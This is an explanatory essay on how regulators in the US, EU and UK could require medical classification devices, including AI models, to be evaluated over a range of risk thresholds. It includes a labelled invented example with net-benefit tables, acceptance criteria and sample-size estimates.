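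*A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the dialysis study had 142 participants and used the threshold technique, in which researchers change one feature of a choice until the participant's answer changes. To find a risk threshold, they could describe a biopsy and raise the stated risk of cancer until the participant would agree to the biopsy.

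Hogan Lovells also quotes the guidance's advice that researchers running such a study should generally not extrapolate beyond the levels they asked about, so a study of risks from 5% to 20% could not justify a threshold of 2%. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) adds that people who take a survey on their own should first complete a tutorial and a quiz. This would help prevent the misunderstandings that made doctors' answers about blood clots hard to interpret. But Hogan Lovells cautions that FDA has rarely relied on preference studies so far, and that a good one can take considerable time and money.

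The FDA is still collecting opinions on how to regulate chatbots and similar systems. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposed no policy but asked for comments by 19 October on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes an approach in which companies would assess a system's competence with benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically.

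The paper would grade risk on two scales, how autonomously the system acts and how much harm its incorrect outputs could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A benchmark for a system that advises people whether to seek care would need to count advice that is too cautious separately from advice that is not cautious enough, because a single error rate would treat the two as equally bad.

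Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could show whether a device remains useful over a range of thresholds, but only if hospitals record what happens to patients it does not flag.

### Risk management in Europe

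European law differs in making a manufacturer's own risk management central. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) explains how the rules apply to software that classifies patients. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software used for diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must be involved in assessing it. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

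The international standard ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A false negative does not always harm the patient. If a test misses one in every 100 people tested, and one in ten of those missed suffers serious harm, the probability of serious harm is one in 1,000. A companion report, ISO/TR 24971, gives an example scale on which that probability counts as "frequent".

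The manufacturer places each risk in a grid of probability and severity, and decides in advance which parts of the grid are acceptable. Each level of probability is usually ten times the next, and Haimerl and Reich assume the same for severity. Under that assumption, a manufacturer that puts a missed case one severity level above an unnecessary intervention has chosen a cost ratio of about 10. If the manufacturer rounded to the nearest level, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 32, which means a threshold between 3% and 24%. It would make sense to test the device over that range instead of treating 10 as exact.

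Haimerl and Reich argue that the law effectively requires manufacturers to weigh errors by their consequences when they develop and evaluate a model, if doing so would substantially reduce risk. They acknowledge that this requirement is not explicit in either the regulation or the standards. In *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026) still find no clear guidance on how to connect a model's performance measures with risk management.

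The EU's AI Act adds general duties. The proposal that Haimerl and Reich examined required developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they had set beforehand to suit the system's purpose. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also calls for an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy metrics. A manufacturer could meet these duties with either a decision curve or sensitivity and specificity at one cut-off.

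In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices, while the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which ones are worth paying for. NICE typically compares a product's cost with the years of healthy life it adds. That calculation puts a value on both missed cases and unnecessary interventions, but it uses average values and is separate from the decision to allow a device onto the market.

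### How much a wrong cost ratio can matter

Haimerl and Reich reviewed the 30 most recent eligible papers from a November 2022 PubMed search to find out whether researchers weigh errors by their consequences. Only one paper, on acute coronary syndrome, accounted for the consequences of errors when assessing its model. The others relied on measures such as accuracy, sensitivity and AUC. The search required the words "machine learning", "classification" and a form of "metric", so it may have missed papers by medical statisticians, who are more likely to draw decision curves.

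Haimerl and Reich then calculated how much harm comes from using a cut-off that suits the wrong cost ratio. They used formulas that resemble the error rates of typical classifiers, not a real model. Total risk is

false positive rate + c × false negative rate,

where c is the cost ratio multiplied by the odds of disease in the population. At c = 1, the two error rates count equally. If 10% of patients have the disease, this means a cost ratio of 9, and c = 10 means a cost ratio of 90.

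The table shows how much higher total risk is at the cut-off for c = 1 than at the best cut-off when c is really 2 or 10. The last column comes from applying their formulas to the best cut-offs they report.

| Sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off for c = 1 | Extra risk if c is 2 | Extra risk if c is 10 | Healthy patients flagged at the best cut-off for c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 7% | 98% | 15% |
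| 86% | 8% | 126% | 53% |
| 78% | 10% | 159% | 77% |
| 73% | 11% | 196% | 96% |

A tenfold change in the cost ratio can raise total risk by up to 196%, but this figure has little relevance to useful devices. At the best cut-off for that case, the classifier flags 96% of healthy patients and has practically the same total risk as treating everyone, so almost all of the improvement comes from ignoring the classifier.

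The 98% figure is more relevant. At 98%, moving the cut-off reduces missed cases from 4% to 0.8% and raises false positives from 4% to 15%, so the classifier is still useful. The results for c = 2 also matter because they suggest that small disagreements about costs do little harm. A range of thresholds from 5% to 20% covers a nearly fivefold difference in the cost ratio.

### A protocol for a model trained at 10 to 1

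Suppose a company has trained a model that counts each missed case ten times as heavily as a false positive. Doctors will use it to decide whom to refer for a scan. A cost ratio of 10 corresponds to a risk threshold of 9.1%, but doctors and patients reasonably use thresholds from 5% to 20%. A protocol for testing the model over that range could have four steps.

1. The company discloses the 10-to-1 weighting, how it applied it, and the cut-off it intended doctors to use.
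2. It recalibrates the scores on one group of patients, then locks the model.
3. Before the test, it records the range of thresholds and the reasons for it, the expected prevalence, the comparator and the criterion for passing.
4. It tests the locked model on new patients and publishes the whole decision curve.

The order matters because recalibrating on the test patients would break FDA's rule against adjusting a model after seeing the results.

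In this invented example, the test includes 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the disease. Weighting has multiplied the odds in the original scores by ten. For simplicity, recalibration is assumed to recover the true risks exactly.

| Patients | True risk | Cases | Score before recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 39% |
| 1,500 | 12% | 180 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 77% |
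| 500 | 70% | 350 | 96% |

The comparator is a points score that doctors already use. It accurately assigns a risk of 3% to 6,000 patients, 8% to 2,500 and 41% to 1,500.

The company could sell the model in three forms. The first would show the original scores, which doctors might read as risks. The second would show a positive result for any original score above 50%, the cut-off that matches a cost ratio of 10. The third would show the recalibrated risks.

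| Policy | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 9.1% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, read as risks | 0.0526 | 0.0100 | −0.0125 |
| Positive or negative result only | 0.0663 | 0.0558 | 0.0225 |
| Recalibrated risks | 0.0684 | 0.0558 | 0.0375 |
| Existing points score | 0.0653 | 0.0532 | 0.0400 |
| Treat all | 0.0526 | 0.0100 | −0.1250 |
| Treat none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who tested only at a threshold of 9.1% would find the positive-or-negative version and the recalibrated version equally good, and both better than the points score. But at 20%, the recalibrated version is better than the positive-or-negative version by the equivalent of 15 cases per 1,000 patients, and the points score is better than both.

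### What each criterion would pass

The regulator could require the model to beat both default policies at every threshold in the range, or to do no worse than the points score at every threshold. It could instead require the model to have less average regret than the points score over the range, which would allow the model to do worse at some thresholds.

| Version of the model | Beats both defaults throughout | No worse than the points score throughout | Less average regret than the points score |
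|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, read as risks | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Positive or negative result only | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Recalibrated risks | Passes | Fails above 10.7% | Depends on the weighting |

Comparing the model with the default policies of treating everyone and treating no one reveals the most dangerous problem. A doctor who read the original scores as risks would refer all 10,000 patients at any threshold up to 17%, so using the model would be no better than treating everyone. At thresholds between 10% and 17%, it would be worse than treating no one.

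This test is easy to pass, though. The positive-or-negative version passes even though it works badly for people with a threshold of 20%. The test also needs fairly few patients when a model clearly beats the defaults. If the recalibrated risks are accurate, the hardest comparisons are with treating everyone at 5% and treating no one at 20%, and a study of about 500 patients would have a better than 80% chance of showing a significant advantage in both. Testing a model that is barely better than a default takes far more patients, as in the earlier prostate example.

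Requiring the model to match the points score throughout the range is much stricter. The recalibrated model loses by only 0.0025 at a threshold of 20%, the equivalent of 2.5 cases per 1,000 patients. A regulator could allow a small loss, called a non-inferiority margin, and require the confidence interval to stay within it. If the two models disagree about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients at that threshold, and 280 of those 1,000 have the disease, the interval for the difference runs from −0.0060 to 0.0010, so the model would fail even with a margin of 0.005.

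Small margins need very large studies. If the models were in fact equally good at 20% and disagreed about the same share of patients, these are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of passing at that one threshold:

| Largest acceptable loss, in cases per 1,000 patients | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 |
| 2.5 | 41,000 |
| 1 | 255,000 |

Whether the recalibrated model beats the points score depends on which bounded average is used. The points score does better by 0.0002 in average regret under the bounded-threshold Brier score, but the recalibrated model does better by 0.0005 under the bounded-threshold log loss, which gives more weight to low thresholds. A company that could choose between these averages after the test would choose the one its model passed. An average is therefore suitable as a condition of approval only if the protocol fixes the weights and someone has justified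 them.

A reasonable rule would require the model to beat both defaults throughout the range, with confidence intervals, and require the developer to report the difference between the model and the comparator at every threshold. A regulator could refuse a model that was clearly and substantially worse than the comparator over part of the range, or limit its approved use. Requiring proof that a model is no worse at any threshold would keep out models that most patients would benefit from.

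### Multiple tests, subgroups and labels

Whether testing many thresholds increases the risk of false positives depends on the rule for passing. If a company could pass by succeeding at any one of 16 thresholds, and each test had a 2.5% error rate, a useless model would have up to a one-in-three chance of passing. The real chance would be lower because results at neighbouring thresholds are similar. If the model must succeed at all 16, the chance of wrongly passing it is at most 2.5%, so no correction for multiple testing is necessary. FDA's example uses the same principle when it requires both sensitivity and PPV to meet their criteria.

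A company might want approval for part of the range if its model fails at one end. The protocol can allow this by fixing the order of the tests, for instance from 20% down to 5%, and stopping at the first failure. The approved range is then the set of thresholds at which the model passed, and the chance of a false claim is still no more than 2.5%.

A model can pass overall and still give wrong advice to a group of patients. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 people whom the recalibrated model puts at 2% are over 80, and 60 of them have the disease. Their true risk is 6%, so anyone in this group with a threshold of 5% should be referred, but the model advises against referral. The overall figures don't show the error because the other 4,000 people have a risk of only 1%, which brings the average to the predicted 2%.

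A regulator cannot demand the same proof for every subgroup, because some are too small. Even if the model missed no cases in a group, the study would need 72 unflagged patients from that group before the upper confidence limit on their risk fell below 5%. In FDA's example, the smallest racial group makes up 0.3% of the sample, or about 75 people, and the model would flag at least a fifth of them, leaving about 60 unflagged at most. A more realistic rule would require proof for a few large groups named in the protocol. For the other groups, the study would report the results and investigate any sign of harm.

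The label should let a doctor tell whether the test results apply to a particular decision. For the recalibrated model, it could state:

- the intervention, here referral for a scan
- the range tested, 5% to 20%, and the prevalence in the test, 10%
- that the company trained the model at 10 to 1 and then recalibrated it, with the date and source of the data
- that the existing points score did better at thresholds above about 11%
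- any group for which the risks were inaccurate or the evidence was too weak.

The FDA notes that warning users about a significant risk to a subgroup may not control that risk adequately. If a model underestimates risk for people over 80, for example, the company should correct the model for that group or exclude the group from the approved use, because a busy doctor may never read the label.

### The case for and against a requirement

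The main argument for requiring a test over a range of thresholds is that doctors and patients will use a device at thresholds its developer did not choose. The invented model shows how a test at one cost ratio can miss serious problems at others. But no study has shown that patients do better when a regulator requires a test over a range, and Haimerl and Reich's calculations concern artificial classifiers.

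Manufacturers could object to the burden of testing over a range. Drawing the decision curve adds almost no expense, since it needs no extra data. Choosing the range is more expensive, especially if it requires a preference study. However, the thresholds for a prostate biopsy do not depend on which company made the software, so one study could serve every device used for that decision. Small companies and makers of devices for rare diseases would have more trouble recruiting enough patients. For them, a regulator could accept wider confidence intervals before sale and require more data afterwards.

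Any acceptance criterion involves a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is, so the more fundamental objection, that regulators should not make this judgement, is not specific to testing over a range. In FDA's example, a device meets a minimum sensitivity of 75% and a minimum PPV of 50% but is of no use to a person with a threshold of 5%. A range leaves more room for disagreement than a single cut-off, and the regulator can ask the company to justify the limits without choosing them itself. The regulator would still have to reject an unreasonable range, and should explain why in public.

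Companies could also manipulate the range. The recalibrated model in the example beats the points score at every threshold from 5% to 10%, so its maker would prefer to end the range at 10%. Writing the limits into a protocol does not fully prevent this, because the company will usually have seen the model's decision curve in earlier data. A company could also choose a weak comparator or recruit patients in whom the model looks good.

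The best protection is for someone other than the company to set the range. A guideline panel that includes patients could publish a range for each common decision, and regulators could apply it to all competing devices. Where no such range exists, the regulator could require the company's range to include every cut-off in current guidelines. The company should also have to publish the curve beyond both limits, so readers can see whether the range stops just before the model starts to fail.
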